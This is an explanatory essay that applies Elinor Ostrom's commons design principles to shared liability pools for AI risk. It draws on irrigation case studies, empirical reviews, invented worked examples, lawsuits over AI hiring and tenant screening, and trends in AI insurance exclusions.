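# Ostrom's design principles and shared liability pools for AI risk

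## Ostrom's eight principles and how a liability pool works

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom listed eight "design principles" common to communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. The principles became the standard checklist for people who study shared fisheries and forests, and some writers have since applied them to shared data and software.

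A liability pool is a fund or mutual promise through which members jointly pay the damages each owes to people it has harmed. Firms that build or use artificial intelligence have a reason to want one, because some harm will happen even when everybody takes reasonable care, and one firm alone may not be able to pay for it. But like farmers who share a canal, pool members are tempted to take a bit more than their share, contribute a bit less, and leave the monitoring to others. Hardly anyone has written about Ostrom's principles and liability pools together, so a comparison between them rests mostly on argument.

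### A canal in Valencia

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, where it is difficult to exclude users and what one user takes leaves less for the others. Water in an irrigation canal is an example, but a weather forecast is not, because a farmer who reads it leaves just as much for the neighbours. Ostrom distinguished the canal, which all the farmers use together, from the water they draw from it, which only one of them can put on a field. She called the people who draw the water appropriators. They can ruin the arrangement by taking too much water or by neglecting the canal, since farmers who skip the cleaning benefit from it as much as those who do it.

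One of her cases is the irrigated plain around Valencia, in eastern Spain. Rain is scarce there, and the Turia River feeds eight main canals that water about 16,000 hectares. More than 80 per cent of the farms are smaller than one hectare. On 29 May 1435, 84 irrigators from two of the canals met and approved written rules on who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, and what fines to levy. Some of the rules predate the Christian conquest of the city in 1238. Farmers were still meeting to revise the rules when Ostrom wrote, some 550 years after the 1435 meeting.

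In an ordinary dry season, water flows down the canal and the farmers take it in a fixed order. Each farmer in turn opens the gate and takes as much as the crops need, as long as none is wasted. A farmer who isn't there when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. Everyone can therefore count on getting enough, but nobody knows exactly when, and a farmer whose vegetables are wilting sometimes has to wait while others take their water.

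### The eight principles

1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may take from the resource and where the resource ends. In Valencia the right to water belongs to the land. Fields that had irrigation before the conquest have it still, the dry land beside them does not, and some plots get water only in times of plenty. Farmers who maintain the canal know that no newcomer will carry off the benefit.

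2. Rules that fit the place, and burdens in proportion to benefits. In a severe drought Valencia's fixed order gives way, and the crops in most need go first. Alicante, further down the coast, has had a dam since 1594 and auctions its water instead. In all the Spanish districts Ostrom compared, the farmers who receive the most water also pay the most in fees.

3. A say in the rules. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. Valencia's farmers meet every second or third year to elect the head of their canal, the syndic, and a committee of irrigators decides when to close the canal for repairs.

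4. Monitors who answer to the users. Paid ditch-riders patrol the canals. The syndic supervises them, and the syndic must own and farm land on the same canal. The farmers also watch one another at almost no cost, because whoever is next in line is already standing by the gate.

5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition. The best records come from nearby Castellón, which had nearly the same system. Guards and farmers there brought 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. The rules allowed heavy fines, but the actual ones came to a few pennies at most, and they varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means.

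6. Quick, cheap settlement of disputes. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside a door of the cathedral. There are no lawyers. The syndics of the other canals question the parties in front of a crowd and decide on the spot, while the syndic of the canal in dispute stands aside.

7. Freedom to organise. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. No government official had much part in the daily enforcement of Valencia's. Where officials hold that only they may set rules, as in the Nova Scotian fishery of Port Lameron, a fisher who dislikes a local rule can go over the neighbours' heads to have it struck down.

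8. Nested layers, for larger systems. Small groups handle small matters and a wider body handles what affects them all. Each Valencian canal runs itself. The seven syndics who make up the court also sit as a coordinating committee, which decides when all seven canals will switch to their low-water procedures.

Ostrom's account of how the eight principles work together matters more for a liability pool than any single principle. She borrowed the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had applied it to taxpayers. People pay taxes willingly as long as they believe that most others pay too, and they believe this partly because cheats get caught. In the same way, each farmer on the canal promises to keep to their turn if the others do. Monitoring makes this promise sensible because it lets farmers find out what the others are doing.

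Even a small fine shows the offender, and everybody who hears about it, that somebody noticed the theft. A very large fine on a normally honest farmer with a dying crop would do more harm than good, because it would cause resentment in someone whose cooperation the others still need. Penalties rise for repeat offenders, in some communities as far as banishment. Ostrom estimated that Castellón's thousand or so households had about 25,000 chances to steal water in a year, and roughly 200 thefts were recorded. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers kept the rules about 97 per cent of the time.

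### How well the list has held up

Ostrom drew her principles from field studies by anthropologists, historians, engineers and others. She and her colleagues at Indiana University built a bibliography of these studies, which had nearly 5,000 cases by 1989, then screened the cases and coded a much smaller set in a common format. The communities that had lasted had very different rules. Swiss villagers inherited grazing rights through the male line, Japanese villages gave rights to households, and Valencia tied rights to plots of land. Ostrom therefore looked for broader features that the rules had in common.

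She then compared 14 cases or groups of cases. The six she judged robust showed all the principles that applied to them, and none of the five failures showed more than three. Most of the first result is true by construction, as she acknowledged, because she had drawn the list from the long-lived cases. The failures are stronger evidence, as are the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, which appear twice in her comparison. The basins met two of the principles while the pumpers were racing to drain them, and all eight after the pumpers had negotiated limits and set up bodies to police them. That arrangement had lasted 30 or 40 years when she wrote.

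Ostrom called the list "still quite speculative" and would not say that the principles were necessary. She also limited her cases to renewable resources within one country, with 50 to 15,000 people depending on them, whose users could badly hurt one another but not outsiders. That last restriction makes the list harder to apply to liability, where the injured party is very often an outsider.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), the largest check of Ostrom's principles, came twenty years after her book. It scored 91 studies published since then from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). Two people scored every study, and the review used the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from writers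 who were not reporting on any particular community.

From the more detailed studies they drew 77 cases. For each they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two, which made eleven features. Rearranged as success rates, their counts look like this:

| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
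|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Burdens in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. A say in the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4a. Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
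| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap settlement of disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Freedom to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every row shows an association in the direction Ostrom predicted. For every principle except nested layers, the probability of such an uneven split arising by chance was below 5 per cent; for nested layers it was 6.5 per cent. The contrast is most striking for monitors who answer to the users. Graduated sanctions are less closely associated with success, as seven of the twenty communities that had them failed. The totals differ between rows because field researchers often did not mention a principle, and Cox and colleagues left those entries blank.

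Those results cover one feature at a time, but *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) examined combinations. Teams of three recoded 69 of the same cases, covering irrigation, fisheries and forests, with a stricter test of success that required the resource to be in good condition and its users to be free of serious conflict. The 39 successes had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, and the 30 failures had 4.3. No single feature was enough for success, but a combination of more than eight greatly improved the odds. Rules suited to local conditions, and burdens proportional to benefits, were common among the successes and rare among the failures for all three types of resource. Graduated sanctions were the next most important feature.

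This paper reanalyses much of the same evidence, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Only 27 of its 69 cases had complete information, and the researchers could not tell whether graduated sanctions existed in 21 of the 69, including 12 of the 20 fisheries. According to the paper's text, every case with ten or eleven features succeeded, but its breakdown gives success rates for these cases of 86 per cent in irrigation and 83 per cent in forestry.

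Ostrom reviewed 33 cases that other scholars had published, and three-quarters of them gave the principles strong or moderate support. The pattern is real enough, but its meaning is disputed. In *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, the political scientist Arun Agrawal objected that research on the commons had relied chiefly on success stories. Researchers had proposed about 35 different factors as critical, seldom tested them against one another, and paid too little attention to the context in which rules operate. A list drawn from institutions that lasted can name features they happen to share without naming what made them last. In *Common Property Institutions and Sustainable Governance of Resources*, Agrawal went further and called making such lists "a flawed and impossibly costly research task".

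The later reviews partly address this because they include many failures, which do differ from the successes. But they don't establish whether the principles cause success or result from it. In one example that Cox and colleagues discuss, Agrawal and Chhatre examined 95 community-managed forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without. This was presumably because villagers were more likely to hire guards, and to fine people more often, when a forest was already in trouble. Graduated sanctions could likewise be a result of cooperation rather than its cause, since a community whose members already trust one another can keep its fines small. Cleaver, who studied water use in western Zimbabwe, found villagers who preferred long negotiation to penalties, and whose cooperation seemed to come from family ties, church groups and savings clubs. Ostrom's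 list is probably best used as a set of questions to ask about an arrangement that is struggling or still being planned. It is less useful as a recipe, since a new pool that followed all eight principles might not last.

### A liability pool in numbers

Suppose ten regional lenders use the same AI system to help decide on loan applications. (The lenders and all figures that follow are invented.) The developer is the firm that builds an AI model or system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to work, here each lender. The user is the person who relies on its output or is subject to its decisions, including both the loan officer who reads the score and the applicant who is refused.

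Each lender tests the system, trains its staff and audits a sample of refusals, but some people with good credit still get turned down for bad reasons. Residual risk is the chance and size of harm that remain after precautions like these. A liability pool deals with the part of this risk that lenders end up paying for, which is less than the whole because many wrongly refused applicants never find out or never sue.

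The ten lenders set up a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures. Each pays a contribution of $100,000 at the start of the year, which makes $1 million. Each also agrees to bear the first $50,000 of any loss it has, called the retention, and the pool pays the rest. The mutual spends $200,000 of its fund on reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, leaving $800,000 for claims. In return, a large outside company will pay whatever the pool owes above $1.5 million in a year, up to a further $3 million.

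In an ordinary year, three lenders lose lawsuits, for $150,000, $250,000 and $350,000. Each pays the first $50,000 of its loss, and the pool pays the remaining $600,000. The $200,000 left in the pool goes back to the members.

Suppose that in a bad year the developer ships a faulty update, six of the ten lenders install it, and each of the six owes $450,000. After the retentions, the pool owes $2.4 million. The reinsurer covers the $900,000 above its threshold, and the pool must pay the remaining $1.5 million but has only $800,000. The mutual therefore makes a call, which requires every member to pay an additional $70,000. Shipowners' mutual clubs also use calls. Each lender hit by the update has now paid $220,000 in total, instead of the $450,000 it would have paid alone. The other four have each paid $170,000 despite having no loss. Without reinsurance, the call would have been $140,000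 per member.

A pool is most likely to fail when it makes a call, because the four lucky lenders must then send money to competitors, after the loss has happened, with only a promise to make them do it. If one of the ten has gone bankrupt, the other nine owe nearly $78,000 each instead of $70,000. The bankrupt lender is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages for which it is liable, and it may be unable to pay its calls either.

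Moral hazard and adverse selection can cause problems in a pool before any loss occurs. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. The retention is meant to limit this, since a lender that skips its audits still risks $50,000 of its own money on each loss. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest firms to be the most eager to join. If careful and careless lenders all pay the same $100,000 contribution, the careful ones subsidise the careless ones, and eventually a careful lender will realise this and leave. The average risk of the remaining members then rises, and the pool has to raise the contribution.

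The faulty update also produced a correlated loss, which hits many members at once because it has a shared cause. Pools cope badly with these losses. Suppose a worse fault costs each of the ten lenders $1 million. The pool owes $9.5 million after retentions, the reinsurer pays its maximum of $3 million, and the call comes to $570,000 each. Every lender ends up paying $720,000. The $280,000 each lender saves comes entirely from the reinsurer, net of its premium, and not from other members. Sharing among members helps only when some lose less than others, and ten firms that run the same model may have similar losses.

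The cash in the fund is much like the water in an irrigation canal, because a dollar paid on one member's claim is not available for the next. It is harder to say whether the residual risk behind the claims is also a common-pool resource.

### Pools of reports

Firms can also share information through an incident-report pool, which is a store of reports on AI failures and near misses. Suppose one of the ten lenders notices that the system misreads the income of seasonal workers. If that lender files a report, the other nine can correct for the fault before anybody sues them, whereas the liability pool would pay after they were sued.

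The same body could run both, but they need different rules. There is no reason to ration reading, since a lender can read every report without leaving fewer for the others, but the labor needed to write, check and organize the reports is scarce. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, similarly notes that copying shared training data does not diminish it, but that people have limited effort to spend on documenting, hosting and maintaining it. Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance*, accordingly extend monitoring to cover the quality of what goes into a shared store as well as who uses it.

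Another difference is that members of a liability pool gain by claiming too much, while members of an incident-report pool gain by not reporting incidents. An honest report takes staff time, helps competitors, and may be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the firm that wrote it.

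## Who bears the residual risk of AI-assisted decisions now

Suppose a 54-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job at a regional retailer. The retailer rents screening software from a vendor, so the vendor is the developer here and the retailer is the deployer. The software gives her a low score, partly because of a gap in her work history, and a rejection arrives within the hour. If someone had read her application properly, she would have got the job. She finds another one four months later and is $30,000 poorer. (She and the retailer are invented, and so are their figures.)

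At this point she bears the whole loss, and in most cases like hers it probably stays with the person harmed. To pass it on, she has to find out that software scored her, find a law that makes somebody liable, and win her case. If she wins, the contract between the retailer and the vendor determines how they split the bill, and their insurance policies determine how much an insurer pays.

### Who is liable in law

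Who bears the residual risk depends a lot on whether precautions affect liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing, and the person harmed bears the residual risk. Under strict liability, the firm pays however careful it was. American discrimination law is somewhere in between. A rejected applicant can sue over "disparate impact", where a practice that looks neutral screens out a disproportionate share of a protected group. She doesn't have to prove intent, but the employer can defend the practice with a good enough business reason.

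American courts have long held employers responsible for hiring they delegate, so the retailer can't avoid liability by leaving the screening to someone else. Whether the vendor is also liable is less settled, and the leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

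In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday can be liable under discrimination statutes as its customers' agent if they let its software reject job applicants. Workday had argued that it was only a software vendor and that the statutes did not apply to it. Lin reasoned that the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and that customers who let the software reject applicants have handed Workday a job that employers traditionally do.

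At the hearing, the judge asked about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers in this example don't know that it does. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

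In June 2026 the same judge also let claims under California law go ahead. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. A vendor might therefore owe damages even when the retailer that used its software does not.

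These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for further classes, which Workday estimates could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from the nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

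Workday and its customers are much better placed than an applicant to know whether the software scored that applicant. The plaintiffs also asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that a magistrate judge refused the request in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. The bookkeeper would probably face the same obstacle.

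A similar case about housing has already ended. In 2022, two Massachusetts renters, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, and a community organisation sued SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords. They said the scores were disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers, in part because SafeRent relied on credit history and ignored the voucher. A voucher pays over 73 per cent of the rent on average, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, on its case page, *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*.

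SafeRent's defence was much like Workday's. Its lawyers argued that landlords made the final decision (Insurance Journal, *Suit Claiming Racial, Income Bias in Rental Algorithm Settled for $2.2 Million*, 2024). In July 2023 the judge let the federal housing claims proceed against both SafeRent and a landlord, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that landlords relied on the score alone.

SafeRent then settled for up to $2.275 million without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024). The settlement also changes the product for five years. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who request a score must now certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher. Because the case settled, the court never issued a final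 ruling on who pays when a score is unfair.

In both cases the vendor's exposure depended on how much its customers relied on the software. The vendor looks like the decision-maker if a landlord relies on the score alone, but if a recruiter reviews every application, it looks more like a supplier of information and the employer is more responsible for the decision. Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control" and that it designs its tools around human oversight. Such a design may well prevent some bad decisions, but it also gives the vendor grounds to blame customers for the rest.

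California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That defence would have left the injured person with nobody to collect from, since an AI system has no money. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else shares the fault, so the retailer and the vendor can still blame each other. A narrower Connecticut rule, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

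The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. But the directive compensates people only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help the bookkeeper.

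A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped job applicants. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to let courts presume, in some cases, that a firm's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. European applicants can still sue under national discrimination law, but without that presumption.

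In the United States, a discussion draft in Congress called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft is not law, and its wording seems better suited to an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers than to a hiring tool that ranks applicants as its customer asked but does so unfairly.

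### How contracts move the loss

Once a court has decided who owes the applicant, the contract between vendor and deployer can shift the cost from one to the other. A liability cap limits what the vendor must pay its customer, often to about a year's fees. An indemnity is a promise by either side to cover the other's losses from a particular kind of claim.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that vendors' caps push residual risk onto the businesses that deploy AI, and from them onto consumers. Lawyers who defend employers seem to share this worry. After the June ruling, lawyers on the law firm Duane Morris' podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, said that employers cannot assume their liability concerns end with the vendor, and advised them to review their warranties, indemnities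 and audit rights. This is weaker evidence than a count of actual contracts would be, since large customers can negotiate terms that a regional retailer can't.

The amounts at stake can be large for a small firm. Suppose the bookkeeper is one of twenty applicants whom the software wrongly screened out, each lost $30,000, and a court orders the retailer to pay all $600,000. The retailer pays the vendor $60,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The retailer also has an insurance policy with a retention of $100,000. Leaving out legal costs, the loss divides like this:

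| Situation | Vendor pays | Retailer pays | Insurer pays | Applicants go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order alone | $0 | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| With the capped contract | $60,000 | $540,000 | $0 | $0 |
| With the contract and insurance | $60,000 | $100,000 | $440,000 | $0 |
| Insurance excludes AI, and the retailer has only $300,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $240,000 |

A cap binds only the firms that signed the contract. The bookkeeper never signed it, so if a court accepts the argument in *Mobley*, she can sue the vendor directly for her full loss. The vendor may then look for a clause that makes the retailer reimburse it. Direct liability is probably the most important practical effect the case could have, because a vendor could no longer treat the cap as the most that a biased product will cost it per customer.

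Since 2023 some AI developers, including Microsoft and Anthropic, have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over their models' output. These indemnities are valuable to a publisher or a software company, but they would not help a retailer facing a discrimination suit.

### What insurers cover, and what they are starting to exclude

Most business insurance policies were written before companies used generative AI and do not mention it, so insurers have been covering AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). About twenty years ago, insurers discovered they were accidentally covering hacking and data breaches in the same way. They excluded these losses from their standard policies and began to sell separate cyber insurance.

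Insurers have started to exclude AI-related damages from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies.

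That figure is a share of requests, so it does not mean that 80 per cent of businesses have lost their cover. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion. Existing policies keep their wording until renewal, and CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which exclusions are normal. Until then, many deployers have cover that their insurers never priced and may soon withdraw.

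The exclusions may also not apply to the bookkeeper's case. American employers usually insure against discrimination claims through a separate employment practices policy, while the new standard form is for general liability. The form's definition of generative AI is broad, covering any system trained on data that can "create content or responses". An insurer would say that a score on a job application is a response, and the retailer would say that nobody calls a ranking tool generative AI. Lyons expects a lot of litigation over what the exclusions cover.

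Insurers have reasons for caution beyond the small number of past losses. CSIS applies nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and finds that generative AI clearly fails three. The worst possible loss is too large, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. Without that last information, an insurer can't charge careless firms more than careful ones, which exposes it to moral hazard and adverse selection. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one faulty unit.

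A few insurers do sell cover written for AI. Munich Re, for instance, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. These specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would be plenty for the retailer but very little for a large developer. CSIS warns that if the mainstream market withdraws, AI adoption could in the worst case come to "a screeching halt". The history of cyber insurance suggests a milder outcome, since firms kept using computers while a separate market developed. But that market took roughly twenty years to mature, and if AI insurance takes as long, deployers would bear more of their own losses in the meantime.

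The largest developers are also underinsured. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in cover. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering, it disclosed that its insurance did not pay the full amount and that it had given uncapped indemnities. It also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurance can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

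An uncapped indemnity seems to be the opposite of the liability caps that worry CSIS, because it moves losses to the developer, which has far more money than a regional retailer and is better able to fix the model. But the indemnity is worth only what the developer can pay when claims arrive. If one faulty model harms the customers of thousands of businesses, and many of those businesses hold indemnities, they will all claim at about the same time from a developer that may already have used up its insurance. CSIS points out that insurers face the same problem of correlated losses.

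### What nobody pays for

After law, contract and insurance have done their work, some of the harm is still with the people who suffered it.

Sometimes no firm is liable, and the bookkeeper's age claim may be one of these cases. Workday has argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have held the same, as HR Dive reports. The California court where Mobley sued took the opposite view in 2017. In April 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether a higher court should settle the question early, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026). If courts accept Workday's reading, an older applicant screened out by a neutral-looking tool would have no federal claim unless she could prove that somebody meant to discriminate by age. Under any negligence rule, an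 injured person likewise has no claim when everyone has been careful. An ordinary liability pool would pay nothing in these cases because its members owe nothing. To cover them, members would have to make the much larger commitment of paying people regardless of fault.

In other cases a firm is liable but can't pay, as with the $240,000 in the last row of the table. A pool is best suited to fill this gap. If the retailer belonged to a solvent pool that covered AI claims, the applicants would get their money, and the other members would share a cost that would have ruined the retailer. One proposal, shared residual liability, would create a similar duty by law, requiring other firms in the industry to pay what the responsible firm can't. Both arrangements have limited money, and a loss too big for the world's insurers would also be too big for a mutual of AI companies.

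The most common uncompensated harms may be those too small to sue over. The bookkeeper's $30,000 loss matters a great deal to her, but that sum might not cover the cost of expert witnesses in a case about an algorithm. Few people have sued over AI hiring tools so far. Experts cited in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) attribute this partly to the complexity of suing over new technology and partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used AI.

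Group lawsuits are meant to address this problem, but they are expensive too. SafeRent's *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) provided $1.175 million for the renters and the cost of running the settlement, and up to $1.1 million for the renters' lawyers. The lawyers' share may be reasonable, since the renters would probably have received nothing without them, but with legal costs this high, a lot of harm has to accumulate before a case is worth bringing. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the age-discrimination group, its 15,000 members would have to sue individually, and most presumably wouldn't.

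Government agencies could bring some of these cases instead, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the two main federal civil rights enforcers to stop using disparate impact (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

Members of a liability pool benefit when applicants don't bring claims, because more money stays in the fund. If only five of the retailer's twenty rejected applicants sue and win, the firms and their insurers split $150,000 of the losses, and the other fifteen applicants bear the remaining $450,000.

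## What deployers share when they share residual risk

The farmers Ostrom studied shared water, which they all wanted, and many of their rules existed to stop people from stealing it. Residual risk is a harm, so no deployer tries to get more than its share. Ostrom's principles can therefore apply to a liability pool only if its members also share something they can use up or spoil.

Four things that deployers share might qualify as common-pool resources: the risk itself, the pool's capacity to pay claims, the industry's standing with insurers and the public, and a collection of incident reports. Under Ostrom's two criteria, each qualifies only if it is hard to exclude users and use depletes it.

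### The risk itself

In *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies*, Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues (2009) pointed out that risk assessment usually concerns things people put into the environment, while research on commons concerns things they take out. They thought commons theory might have to change before it fitted the public hazards that new technologies create. They still considered applying it worth trying, because both fields study private actions that harm the public.

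Risk meets the exclusion criterion for a common-pool resource in an odd sense, since it is hard to keep people from being exposed to it. It doesn't meet the depletion criterion, because when one lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the next lender doesn't face less risk. If both use the same model, the next lender probably faces more risk than it thought.

One way round this is to treat safety as the resource. Angle Journal's *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) describes risk reduction as a global public good, which we should expect people to undersupply. But while people may fail to pay for a public good, such as a weather forecast, they can't use it up. Some researchers apply the idea of a commons to risk anyway. *Institutional Analysis of Nanotechnology Innovation Network, Phoenix, AZ, USA* (Bernstein, 2013) added a network of about 400 organisations to a database of common-pool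 resource cases, and treated managing future risks and benefits as the organisations' shared dilemma.

Pollution is probably a better model. A liability pool can cover only so many losses before it runs out of money, much as a river can absorb only a limited amount of waste before the fish die.

### The pool's capacity to pay

The pool's money clearly meets the depletion criterion, since each payout leaves less for other members. Exclusion is more complicated, because a mutual can easily turn away a firm that never joined but not a member's loss. It has promised to pay, and that promise would be worth very little if it lapsed whenever claims were heavy. Similarly, tying water rights to land in Valencia kept newcomers off the canals, but the farmers still had to deal with one another.

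Capacity to pay is therefore the closest of the four to an irrigation canal, although members draw on it differently. A farmer opens a gate to get more water, while a lender takes more from the pool by skipping an audit, perhaps without anyone there thinking about the pool.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of ten deployers has a one-in-ten chance every year of a $50 million loss, which is an expected loss of $5 million a year. Each can spend $1 million a year on care, such as testing and audits, which cuts the chance to one in 25 and the expected loss to $2 million. A deployer that bears its own losses takes care, because doing so cuts its total expected cost from $5 million a year to $3 million.

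A $50 million loss could bankrupt any one of the ten deployers, so they form a pool that shares all losses equally. Each such loss then costs each member $5 million, which it can survive. But a member that takes care still spends $1 million of its own money, and it recovers only $0.3 million of the $3 million this saves, because the rest goes to the other members.

| Members taking care | Expected yearly cost to a careful member | Expected yearly cost to a careless member |
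|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.0 million | none are careless |
| 9 | $3.3 million | $2.3 million |
| 5 | $4.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 1 | $5.7 million | $4.7 million |
| 0 | none are careful | $5.0 million |

A member that stops taking care saves $0.7 million, whatever the others do. All ten therefore stop, and each pays $5 million a year instead of the $3 million it would have paid if all had kept taking care. Without the pool, they would have paid less on average, but each would have risked a ruinous year.

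The temptation to skimp on care grows with the size of the pool. In a pool of two, a careful deployer keeps half of the $3 million it saves, which is still more than the care costs. In a pool of three it breaks even, and in a pool of four or more it loses money. But a pool needs many members to spread large losses.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this kind of reasoning famous with "The Tragedy of the Commons", his 1968 essay about herders who ruin a shared pasture. *Revisiting the Commons*, by Ostrom and colleagues, summarises his argument that each user ignores the harm their use does to others, and the individual decisions add up to overuse. Hardin's solution was "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise". Ostrom and colleagues objected that he portrayed users as unable to change their situation, whereas people have organised themselves to manage shared resources for thousands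 of years.

The ten deployers face a dilemma only because, in the example's pool, nobody can see whether another member takes care, and a careless member pays no more than a careful one. A retention, which makes each member pay part of its own losses, can resolve the dilemma. Real deployers may also take care because they fear regulators or dislike harming people.

### When claimants drain the fund

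Claimants, as well as deployers, draw on the money. In "The Tragedy of the Asbestos Commons" (2002), the law professor Francis McGovern compared asbestos litigation to Hardin's pasture, with claimants and their lawyers as the herders and the money available from defendants and their insurers as the grass.

By the start of 2001, 600,000 people had sued more than 6,000 defendants over asbestos, according to the economist Michelle White. Defendants and insurers had spent an estimated $54 billion, including legal costs, and 85 companies had filed for bankruptcy.

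Claims can drain a fund. Suppose a bankrupt manufacturer leaves $10 million, just enough to pay the $100,000 it owes to each of 100 people with cancer. Then 400 people who worked with asbestos but are not ill claim $25,000 each. The claims now total $20 million, and if every claimant gets the same fraction, the cancer patients receive $50,000 each. A lawyer who holds back a weak claim gets nothing for that client, and the money goes to other lawyers' clients instead.

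Peter Kraus, a Dallas lawyer who takes only cancer cases, complained that rivals who represent healthy clients are "sucking the money away from the truly injured". The economist David Laband quotes him in *The Tragedy of the Judicial Commons*, a Mises Institute essay, and blames the courts for letting people sue without showing actual harm.

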